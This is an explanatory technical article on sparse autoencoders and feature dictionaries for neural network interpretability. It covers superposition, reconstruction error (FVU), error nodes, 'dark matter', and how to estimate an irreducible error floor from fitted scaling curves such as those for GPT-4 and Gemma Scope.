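# Estimating the irreducible floor of what feature dictionaries can explain in neural networks

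## Sparse dictionaries and the part of an activation they miss

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps, and the numbers in between have no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. One of its main tools is the feature dictionary, a learned set of directions. Researchers approximate the network's internal state as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, which leaves some error. A larger or better-trained dictionary would remove part of this error, but part might remain for any dictionary built with the same family of methods. The lowest error that a family can reach is its floor. Researchers cannot measure the floor directly from a trained dictionary, so they have to infer it from evidence such as how the error falls as dictionaries grow.

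### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer holds a vector of numbers, called the activation at that layer. Much of the work on dictionaries uses activations from the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. The model first converts the token into a vector, its embedding. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one token at a time, then take turns computing something from the sum so far and adding the result to it. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of every layer before it.

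The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself, and it has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions have already written to the same vector. The individual coordinates also have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore little point in asking what a particular coordinate means, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

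### More features than dimensions

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a strict definition hard to give, so *Toy Models of Superposition* roughly defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper also sets out the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as expected if royalty and gender are directions that add.

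A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. If features' directions may overlap slightly, a space of a few thousand dimensions can therefore hold vastly more than a few thousand features. This arrangement, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition. It causes interference, because a feature that is present also looks like a faint trace of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

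Whether it is worth having features share dimensions depends on how often they occur together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, two features that share one dimension. The network writes +1 when the first is present and −1 when the second is. A reader that treats positive numbers as the first feature and negative numbers as the second makes a mistake only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature is present independently on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in 10,000, and the reader leaves about 1% of each feature's variance unexplained. At 50%, the scheme is useless. A linear reader can explain at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

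*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates a slightly larger case with three colours represented in two dimensions. By the geometry in Shi and colleagues' survey, the colours can be given directions 120 degrees apart. When one colour is present at strength 1, its overlap with each of the other two directions is −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the colour exactly. When all three are present equally, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

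Small networks can learn such arrangements on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. But if large models do something similar, then each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and it makes sense to try to recover that set.

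### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this recovery from activations alone, with no list of features to start from. An encoder turns the activation **x** into a code **z**, a list of *n* strengths of which nearly all are zero. A linear decoder then multiplies each direction in the dictionary by its strength and adds up the results to give the reconstruction **x̂**. In the basic version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline at OpenAI, the two steps are:

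**z** = ReLU(*E*(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

**x̂** = *D***z** + **b**

*E* and *D* are learned matrices, **b** and **c** are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss with two terms:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty proportional to the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Either the directions must have a fixed length or the penalty must correct for their length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

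Each dictionary entry, with its direction and strength, is a latent. Many researchers also call latents "features", but latents belong to a dictionary trained on the network under study and may not match the network's own features, even when reconstruction error is low.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active. The ReLU version above relies on the penalty, which grows with each latent's strength and so makes training set strengths too low even for the right latents, an effect called shrinkage. The TopK version, which Gao and colleagues adopted, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths on each input. The JumpReLU version learns a threshold for each latent, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version, which avoids shrinkage because its training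 penalizes the number of active latents rather than their strengths.

Two numbers describe the size of any such dictionary. Width, *n*, is the number of latents it contains. Sparsity, *k* or L0, is the number active on one input, which is fixed in a TopK SAE and an average in the others. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which for the widest dictionary is less than one in 100,000. Width can overstate how many latents a dictionary actually uses. About 65% of the latents in the widest one were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the narrowest. Gao and colleagues changed the training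 to prevent this and ended with 7% dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

### Measuring what is left over

The usual measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Its numerator is the average squared reconstruction error. Its denominator is the variance of the activations, which is the error one would make by ignoring the input and always guessing the mean activation **x̄**:

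FVU = average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² ÷ average of ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²

An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean.

In a small example, the activation is (3, 2, 1), the mean activation is zero, and the dictionary has four latents with directions of length 1. The encoder computes the dot product of the activation with each direction and keeps the two largest values (TopK with *k* = 2).

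| Latent | Direction | Total for (3, 2, 1) | Strength in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from the activation leaves the residual (0, 0.8, −0.6), whose squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The squared length of the activation is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the FVU for this one activation is 1/14, or about 7%.

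Raising *k* to 3 would remove this residual, because it points exactly along latent 3. Keeping *k* at 2 and adding a fifth latent along (0, 2, 1) would also remove it, because the activation would then be a combination of latent 1 and the new latent. Error can also come from a poor choice of strengths. If shrinkage had lowered the two strengths to 2.8 and 1.8, the squared error would have been 1.08 and the FVU 7.7%, with the same latents active. In three dimensions, it is easy to see which fix applies, but inspection can't show this for a residual with thousands of dimensions from a dictionary with millions of latents.

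FVU over a dataset is one average divided by another, so large activations count for more than small ones. Suppose we add a second activation, (0, 0.8, −0.6), which latent 3 reconstructs perfectly. The two activations together have an error of 1 and a total of 15, so their combined FVU is 6.7%, whereas the mean of their separate FVUs is 3.6%. Gao and colleagues largely remove this effect by scaling every activation to the same length before training, but Templeton and colleagues apply one scaling factor to the whole dataset, which does not remove it.

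These choices are one reason to be careful when comparing published figures. Templeton and colleagues report that each of their three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that SAEs at several kinds of site in Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. FVU also measures only squared distance, which may not reflect how much an error affects the network's output.

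### Error nodes

Anyone who uses a dictionary to explain a model's behaviour has to do something with the residual. Dropping it means running the rest of the network on the reconstruction, which changes the behaviour under study. The common alternative is to keep it, as an extra term that makes the sum exact:

activation = weighted sum of active latents + error

Marks and colleagues included error vectors in their search for circuits, the small subnetworks that account for a particular behaviour. One of their test behaviours was the choice of verb form after a singular or plural subject. They treated each latent and each error vector as a node in a graph of the computation, then estimated how much setting each node to its value on a contrasting sentence would shift the model's preference between, say, "is" and "are". They kept the nodes with a large effect. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted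 for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of raw neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The smaller circuit included error nodes. Removing those of the residual stream made performance collapse, while removing those of the attention layers and MLPs did less damage.

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) kept this device in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding an activation. An error node at each layer and token position adds back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so on a given prompt the replacement reproduces the original model exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of understanding. According to Shi and colleagues, 39% of the influence that flows from input to output in the resulting graphs, weighted by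 strength, passes through at least one error node. Error nodes are now routine, and the open-source package *circuit-tracer*, which draws such graphs, computes their effects alongside those of latents and input tokens. The LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* objects that the graphs look like full explanations even though their error nodes have no labels or sparse structure. It adds that the error nodes' share of the influence is especially noticeable on complex, rare or unusual prompts.

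### "Dark matter"

The remainder is also called "dark matter", a name that first had a slightly different meaning. It comes from Chris Olah's note "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in July 2024. Olah described a dictionary of 13 million features that included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, though the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary had found, each correspondingly rarer in the training text. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. Most features might be too rare ever to be found, and Olah left open whether much more efficient methods could reach them.

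In Olah's note, dark matter meant unseen features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used the term for unexplained variance in activations, which is the residual that FVU measures. The two quantities can differ greatly. A million rare features, each present on one token in ten million and contributing a tenth of an activation's typical squared length when present, would together account for only about 1% of the variance if they occurred independently. A dictionary could miss all of them and still have a low FVU. Something other than missing features could also cause a large FVU. Shi and colleagues found other uses of the term, including the share of influence that runs through error nodes, and they caution that these numbers cannot be converted into one another.

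Under either meaning, the remainder may be error that better dictionaries could remove, or it may be a limit. Wider dictionaries have so far reconstructed activations better, which supports the first possibility. But Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fit substantially better with a constant term, which represents error that extra width would not remove.

The answer matters for safety because some plans for advanced AI depend on reading a model's internal state completely enough to rule out dangerous computation. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, security vulnerabilities and power-seeking. An auditor could watch these latents for warning signs, but would not see what the model computes in the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out.

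## What a floor on dictionary error can mean

Gao and colleagues did not expect to need a constant term in their scaling curves. Scaling curves for language models have one because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model sometimes fails to guess the next word. A trained network, by contrast, is deterministic apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, so its activations contain no measurement noise that would set a limit. The SAE also receives as input the same vector it has to rebuild. Any remaining error must therefore come from limits on the dictionary, the code or the training. Calling part of that error "irreducible" is meaningful only if one specifies which of these limits are held fixed.

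### Unlimited width removes the floor

If width has no limit, the floor is zero, even with a single active latent per input. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so all activations lie on the surface of a sphere. Enough latents can cover that surface so densely that every activation is very close to one of them. An encoder that picks the nearest latent and gives it strength 1 then makes almost no error. For a finite dataset, one latent for each activation is enough.

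Gao and colleagues call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It is a lookup table in which each latent stands for one activation, or for a tiny neighbourhood of activations. It reconstructs activations perfectly but explains nothing, because its latents don't show what different activations have in common.

The usual training objective pushes dictionaries this way. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied an idealised version with a perfect encoder and a penalty on the latents' total strength. As width grows, the best dictionary keeps splitting its categories until every direction that occurs in the data has its own latent. This minimises the penalty. If latents have length 1, the strengths that rebuild an activation must add up to at least the activation's length, and they reach this minimum only when every active latent points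 exactly along the activation. The early stages of this splitting are visible in practice. For example, a small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one has separate latents for its digits and letters.

In Gao and colleagues' set-up, an infinitely wide SAE would reconstruct activations perfectly without training. They give each latent a random starting direction, which the encoder and decoder share, and scale the encoder so that reconstructions start at the right length. With infinitely many latents, the *k* that best match an activation all point along it and add up to the activation itself. Gao and colleagues note that this effect sets in very slowly and is unlikely to matter at realistic widths.

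Rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of how accurately a message of a given length can describe a signal, shows how slowly error can fall as a dictionary grows. According to *Sparse Linear Representation* (2009), describing a signal with a single dictionary entry can reach Shannon's limit if the dictionary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in GPT-2 small, explaining half the variance with one latent would take a dictionary of about 2³⁸⁴ latents.

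A wide enough dictionary captures all the variance at any sparsity, so a fitted constant above zero can only describe a narrower class, such as dictionaries of feasible width that come from a particular training method. Descriptions of fitted constants often omit this restriction. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the constant in a scaling curve as "variance no dictionary can capture" at a given sparsity, which is too strong if taken literally.

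### Floors for narrower classes

Several such classes are useful, and each has its own floor. In the definitions below, *V* is the variance of the activations, all averages are over the same dataset, and a code **z** has at most *k* nonzero strengths, all positive. The formulas omit the offset **b**.

The **best-code floor** keeps the trained dictionary *D* and replaces the encoder with a perfect one:

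*F*_code(*D*, *k*) = average of [minimum over **z** of ‖**x** − *D***z**‖²] ÷ *V*

Computing the floor exactly is generally intractable because the number of possible sets of active latents is enormous. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue that an ordinary SAE encoder, with its single matrix multiplication, is too simple to find the best codes. Gao and colleagues noticeably reduced the error by re-optimising only the strengths of the latents the encoder had already picked, so real SAEs have errors above this floor.

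The **best-dictionary floor** also allows any choice of directions, at the same width and sparsity:

*F*_dict(*n*, *k*) = minimum of *F*_code(*D*, *k*) over all dictionaries *D* with *n* latents

The **unlimited-width floor**, *F*_wide(*k*), is the limit of *F*_dict(*n*, *k*) as *n* grows while *k* stays fixed. By the argument above, it is zero. The present error of an SAE is then a sum of gaps:

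present error = (present error − *F*_code) + (*F*_code − *F*_dict) + (*F*_dict − *F*_wide) + *F*_wide

The three brackets are the errors due to the encoder, the choice of directions and limited width. None can be negative, because each floor in the sequence comes from a larger class than the one before.

A small example has all three. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that *d* = 2 and *V* = 1, and only one latent may be active at a time. The best four latents point in directions 90 degrees apart, and rebuilding each activation from its nearest latent leaves 18.2% of the variance unexplained. Now suppose the trained latents point at 0, 60, 180 and 270 degrees, and the encoder picks the nearest latent but sets its strength 10% too low. The error is then 21.1%. Correcting the strengths would remove 0.8 percentage points, and moving the latent at 60 degrees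 to 90 would remove another 2.1. The remaining 18.2 points would gradually disappear as the dictionary grew.

The **any-decoder floor** takes a different route. It keeps the code that the SAE produces and lets the decoder be any function at all, not just a weighted sum of directions. The best possible decoder outputs **m**(**z**), the mean of all the activations that share the code **z**, so the floor is:

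*F*_any = average of ‖**x** − **m**(**z**)‖² ÷ *V*

This is the Bayes error, the error of the best possible predictor of the activation from the code. The rest of the SAE's error is the average squared distance between **m**(**z**) and the linear reconstruction, divided by *V*. In the circle example, *F*_any for the badly placed dictionary is 12.0%, lower than the 18.2% of the best linear dictionary of the same width, so this floor does not belong in the sum of gaps above. A free decoder does better because the latents cover more of the circle on one side than on the other. For example, the latent at 60 degrees covers 30 degrees on one side and 60 on the other, so a low enough strength means the activation is on the wider side.

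This floor is meaningful only if the code stays fixed. If the encoder could adapt to the free decoder, one latent could represent the whole circle by encoding the angle in its strength.

The **training floor** is the lowest error that a given training method reaches, either at one width or as the number of latents grows without limit. Gao and colleagues estimate it at each width by training until the error stops improving, and they describe the result as a bound for their own method. The training floor can stay above zero even when the unlimited-width floor is zero. The table below uses the circle again to compare perfect SAEs with those from an imaginary training method that places every latent correctly but always sets strengths 10% too low.

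| Latents | Error with correct strengths | Error with strengths 10% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.0% |

A curve fitted to the right-hand column would correctly show the error levelling off at 1%. This floor comes from the training method, and a better encoder would remove it at any width. Real training methods can also be improved. Nelson and colleagues reached lower error than standard TopK SAEs by making small changes to the architecture and training, including allowing negative strengths.

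### How slowly error can fall without a floor

A floor of zero matters little if the error approaches it too slowly. The worst case is data with no structure a dictionary can use, such as Gaussian noise that is independent and equally strong in all *d* dimensions. In *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006) proved a bound on how well any dictionary can approximate such data.

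The bound comes from counting. A dictionary of *n* latents contains "*n* choose *k*" different sets of *k* latents, written C(*n*, *k*), and each set can rebuild only the vectors in its own *k*-dimensional subspace. To turn this count into a bound on error, Fletcher and colleagues imagine using the dictionary to send a noise vector to someone else:

1. The sender finds the best set of *k* latents and names it, which takes at most log₂ C(*n*, *k*) bits.
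2. The sender spends another *b* bits on the position within that subspace. Rounding the position adds an error of at most 2^(−2*b*/*k*), as a fraction of the variance.
3. By Shannon's theory, no message of *B* bits can describe such a vector with an error below 2^(−2*B*/*d*).
4. The dictionary's error is at right angles to the rounding error, so the two squared errors simply add up to the total.

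The dictionary's own error must therefore satisfy:

FVU ≥ 2^(−2(log₂ C(*n*, *k*) + *b*)/*d*) − 2^(−2*b*/*k*)

This holds for every *b*. Choosing the *b* that makes the right-hand side largest gives the final form:

FVU ≥ C(*n*, *k*)^(−2/(*d* − *k*)) × (*k*/*d*)^(*k*/(*d* − *k*)) × (1 − *k*/*d*)

When *n* is much larger than *k*, C(*n*, *k*) is close to *n*^*k* ÷ *k*!, so the bound depends on *n* only through the factor *n*^(−2*k*/(*d* − *k*)). For the circle, *d* = 2 and *k* = 1, so this factor is *n*^(−2). This matches the table above, where each doubling of the width cuts the error with correct strengths to about a quarter.

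The bound falls much more slowly in high dimensions. With *d* = 768 and *k* = 32, the exponent is 64/736, or about 0.087, so halving the bound takes about 2,900 times more latents. No dictionary of 32,768 latents can bring the FVU on such noise below 42%, and with 16.8 million latents the limit is still 25%. With 64 active latents instead of 32, halving the bound takes only about 45 times more latents. The number of dimensions the noise fills has an even larger effect. If it filled only 100 of the 768, about twice as many latents would be enough at *k* = 32.

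The bound applies to every dictionary, but choosing the directions carefully does not reduce the error on noise by much. Fletcher and colleagues compared random directions with directions spread as far apart as possible, mostly in 4 to 10 dimensions and with one or two active latents. The two had similar errors, which fell with dictionary width at roughly the rate given by the bound.

The derivation also shows that a wider dictionary passes more information through the same number of active latents. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 362 bits when there are 32,768 to choose from, and about 650 bits when there are 16.8 million. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare dictionaries of different widths by their error alone.

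They also trained SAEs with *k* = 32 on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of a similar dimension. The table shows what these exponents imply if the power laws continue.

| Case | Exponent | Widening needed to halve the error | Fall in error when width grows 512-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, trained SAEs | 0.04 | 34 million times | 22% |
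| Gaussian noise, counting bound | 0.087 | 2,900 times | 42% |
| GPT-2 small activations, trained SAEs | 0.26 | 14 times | 80% |

The trained SAEs improved more slowly than the bound allows. The shortfall could come from their simple encoders, imperfect training or looseness in the bound at these widths, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. But it shows that real activations have much structure that noise lacks.

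Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain a spectrum of components, from highly structured to noise-like. If so, the error curve can appear to level off even when the error has no floor. Suppose that at 32,768 latents, structured components contribute an error of 20% of the variance and noise-like components contribute 10%, and that the two errors fall as power laws with exponents of 0.26 and 0.04. At 16.8 million latents, the structured error is down to 4.0%, but the noise-like error is still 7.8%. Fitting a single power law plus a constant to the total error over this range of widths would give a constant of about 6%, even though both errors keep falling toward zero. However, reducing the noise-like error from 10% to 1% would take 10²⁵ times as many latents.

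For anyone training SAEs, an error that would take 10²⁵ times more latents to remove is effectively permanent. Whether it is truly permanent still matters for deciding what to try next. If the error falls slowly as width grows at fixed *k*, that is little evidence of what would happen with more active latents, a better encoder or a different kind of decoder. Any of these might remove the same error with little extra compute.

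### Requiring interpretable latents

All the floors so far measure only reconstruction error, and an SAE can reach zero error with the wrong features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that the SAE with the lowest error generally fails to recover a network's true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, a network stores three features in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. When their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two partly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The optimal SAE assigns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which rebuilds the activation exactly but gives the second feature a fifth of its true strength and misses the third entirely.

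Very different dictionaries can all reach zero error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a proof that when all activations lie along one line in a space of at least three dimensions, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly, and some pairs of these SAEs have almost no directions in common. The proof uses latents that point mostly perpendicular to the line, paired so that their perpendicular parts cancel.

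One response is to build interpretability into the class by asking for the lowest error among SAEs whose latents each represent a single concept. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) formalize this in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, which describes an SAE by its rate (the average number of active latents), its distortion (the average squared error) and its polysemanticity (how much its latents mix concepts). They compute polysemanticity by subtracting each latent's squared cosine similarity with the closest true concept from 1 and averaging over latents, so it is zero when every latent points along one concept.

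Their most general result is that, for any class of SAEs at a fixed rate, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the achievable error, because it only removes SAEs from the class. How much the error rises depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose there are three concepts with perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. Concepts 1 and 2 appear together on 30% of inputs, concept 3 appears alone on another 30%, and the rest are empty. A dictionary with two latents can use one for the sum of concepts 1 and 2 and the other for concept 3. It makes no error, with 0.6 latents active on average. If each latent may represent only one concept, the best two-latent dictionary has to leave out a concept. At the same rate of 0.6, it misses a third of the activations' total squared length.

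A third latent would bring the error back to zero, but the rate would rise to 0.9. Under Mencattini and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, rate plus distortion always equals the average number of concepts present for SAEs with one concept per latent, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. They found the same kind of trade-off when they trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions.

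The lookup table looks very efficient when rate is measured by the number of active latents, because it has a rate of 1 and no error however many latents it contains. A limit on polysemanticity would rule out many of its entries, because most activations combine several concepts.

Applying such a limit to a real network requires a way to measure polysemanticity without knowing the true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine existing measures on SAEs for Gemma, a family of open language models from Google. A faithful measure should show less polysemanticity when an SAE is allowed to use more latents and make more error. None of the nine clearly did. The worst on TopK SAEs, a score based on a language model's judgments of latent explanations, ranked 89% of the relevant pairs of SAEs in the wrong order.

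## Reading a floor off a fitted scaling curve

The most common way to estimate a floor is to train dictionaries of several widths, fit a curve to their errors and extrapolate to the value the curve approaches as width grows. At best, this value is the training floor of one method. The published curves bend so little that it is hard to tell whether even that floor is above zero.

### The procedure

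The usual curve is a power law plus a constant:

error = *A* × *n*^(−α) + *B*

Here *n* is the width, the exponent α sets how fast the error falls, and *B* is the asymptote, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The fit has five steps:

1. Choose a layer, a sparsity and a training method, and keep them fixed.
2. Train dictionaries at several widths, each until its error stops improving.
3. Measure each dictionary's error on activations that it did not see in training.
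4. Find the values of *A*, α and *B* that bring the curve closest to the measured errors, usually by minimising the squared differences between their logarithms.
5. Read *B* as the floor.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, and adding a constant *B* makes it flatten towards the right. Subtracting the correct *B* from every error would straighten the line again, so the estimate of *B* depends entirely on how much the line bends.

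With three widths, each the same multiple of the one before, a formula gives the constant directly. If the errors are *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃, then:

*B* = (*L*₁*L*₃ − *L*₂²) ÷ (*L*₁ + *L*₃ − 2*L*₂)

Errors of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 give a constant of 0.20, because the amounts above 0.20 halve at each step. If the last error were 4% lower, at 0.24, the constant would fall by a quarter to 0.15. If it were 10% lower, at 0.225, the constant would be zero.

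### The law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted one law to both width and sparsity:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The first exponential is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second is the constant, which depends only on *k*. With 32 active latents, the law simplifies to:

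FVU = 1.49 × *n*^(−0.163) + 0.199

At 16.8 million latents, the fitted curve gives a reducible error of 0.100 and a total error of 0.299, so the constant makes up two-thirds of the total. These values are extrapolated. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of that size but lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so they could not include it in the series of converged dictionaries.

The table evaluates the law at other sparsities.

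| Active latents (*k*) | Exponent of width | Reducible error, 1.05 million latents | Reducible error, 16.8 million latents | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.196 | 0.135 | 0.211 |
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.100 | 0.199 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.188 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.177 |

Increasing the number of active latents, *k*, makes widening the dictionary more effective but hardly lowers the constant. Each doubling of *k* reduces the constant by about 6%, so halving it would take roughly 3,500 times as many active latents. The law cannot hold that far, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues therefore restrict the law to small *k*. The constant must fall faster somewhere beyond the fitted range.

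They also warn that some of their individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates. Their fits include a constant only because they chose a curve that has one. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits pure power laws to the errors of SAEs trained on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. For astronomy papers with *k* = 64, the error is 0.46 × *n*^(−0.15), where *n* is the number of latents. This formula predicts an error of 5% at about 2.7 million latents and zero in the limit. It has no constant term, so it could not have produced a floor whatever the data.

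### How little the curve bends

Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They used layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, where the collection has seven widths from 16,384 to about 1.05 million latents. At each width they took the SAE whose average number of active latents was closest to 60. With *W* for width, the result was:

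FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × *W*^(−0.317)

The asymptote of 0.186 is close to the 0.189 that the GPT-4 law gives for 60 active latents. This may be a coincidence, since the models differ and so do the exponents (0.317 here, 0.189 for GPT-4). The asymptote is above 0.122, Engels and colleagues' estimate of the nonlinear error, the part of the error that a linear map of the activation cannot predict.

The fitted curve, which has a floor of 0.186, gives an FVU of 0.311 at 16,384 latents, 0.251 at 131,072 and 0.219 at 1.05 million. A pure power law, which has no floor, passes through the first and last of these points with an exponent of 0.084 and gives 0.261 at the middle width, only 4% above the curve. The best pure power law for all seven widths is off by at most 2.4%, so the only evidence for the floor is the curve's slight bend away from a power law.

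Other curves without a floor come even closer to Engels and colleagues' curve. One is a broken power law, whose exponent changes at some width. Researchers have fitted such laws to language models whose progress speeds up or slows down. Another is the sum of two power laws, which is expected from a mix of structured and noise-like components. The slow part of the sum uses the Gaussian-noise exponent of 0.04. The table compares these alternatives with Engels and colleagues' curve.

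| Curve | Largest difference over the seven widths | FVU at 16.8 million latents | FVU at 1.07 billion latents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law plus constant | – | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.186 |
| Single power law | 4% | 0.174 | 0.123 | 0 |
| Broken power law (exponent 0.104 up to 131,072 latents, then 0.064) | 1% | 0.184 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Sum of two power laws (exponents 0.56 and 0.04) | 0.4% | 0.192 | 0.162 | 0 |

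The sum of two power laws stays within 0.4% of the fitted curve at every width compared, but as width increases further it approaches zero, while the fitted curve levels off at 0.186. Real measurements would have to be extremely precise to distinguish the two.

Random error matters less than the choice of curve. If each of the seven measurements had an independent error of 1%, the constant would have a standard error of about 0.012. But this estimate assumes that a power law plus a constant is the right form and that all seven dictionaries are equally well trained.

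### Undertrained dictionaries and other causes of a bend

The second assumption is doubtful. A wide dictionary needs more training than a narrow one, and if it doesn't get enough, its error will be too high. The curve then flattens as though it were approaching a floor.

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. Zaher and colleagues applied this rule to Gemma Scope, starting from the 4 billion tokens used at 16,384 latents. They concluded that the widest dictionaries were trained on about a quarter of the tokens needed. The table below shows the same calculation for other widths.

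| Latents | Tokens used | Tokens needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 4 billion (assumed) | 100% |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 15 billion | 52% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 38 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 60 billion | 27% |

The rule comes from a different model and a different type of SAE, so these numbers are rough. But there is direct evidence that some wide Gemma Scope dictionaries have higher error than they could have reached with better training. At the first two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, Zaher and colleagues found that the wider of two dictionaries had the higher error when both had 50 active latents. With perfect training, the wider dictionary would do at least as well, because it could copy the narrower one and leave its remaining latents unused.

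The effect of undertraining on the asymptote of 0.186 depends on which dictionaries are undertrained. If only the widest one is, an error 8% too high at that width is enough to produce the entire constant. With full training, its FVU would be 0.202 instead of 0.219, and the errors at 16,384, 131,072 and 1.05 million latents would lie on a pure power law. Undertraining at the middle widths lowers the fitted constant, because it hides part of the bend in the curve. If the error rises by 5% each time the number of tokens halves relative to the number needed, correcting the errors at all three widths lowers the constant only to about 0.15.

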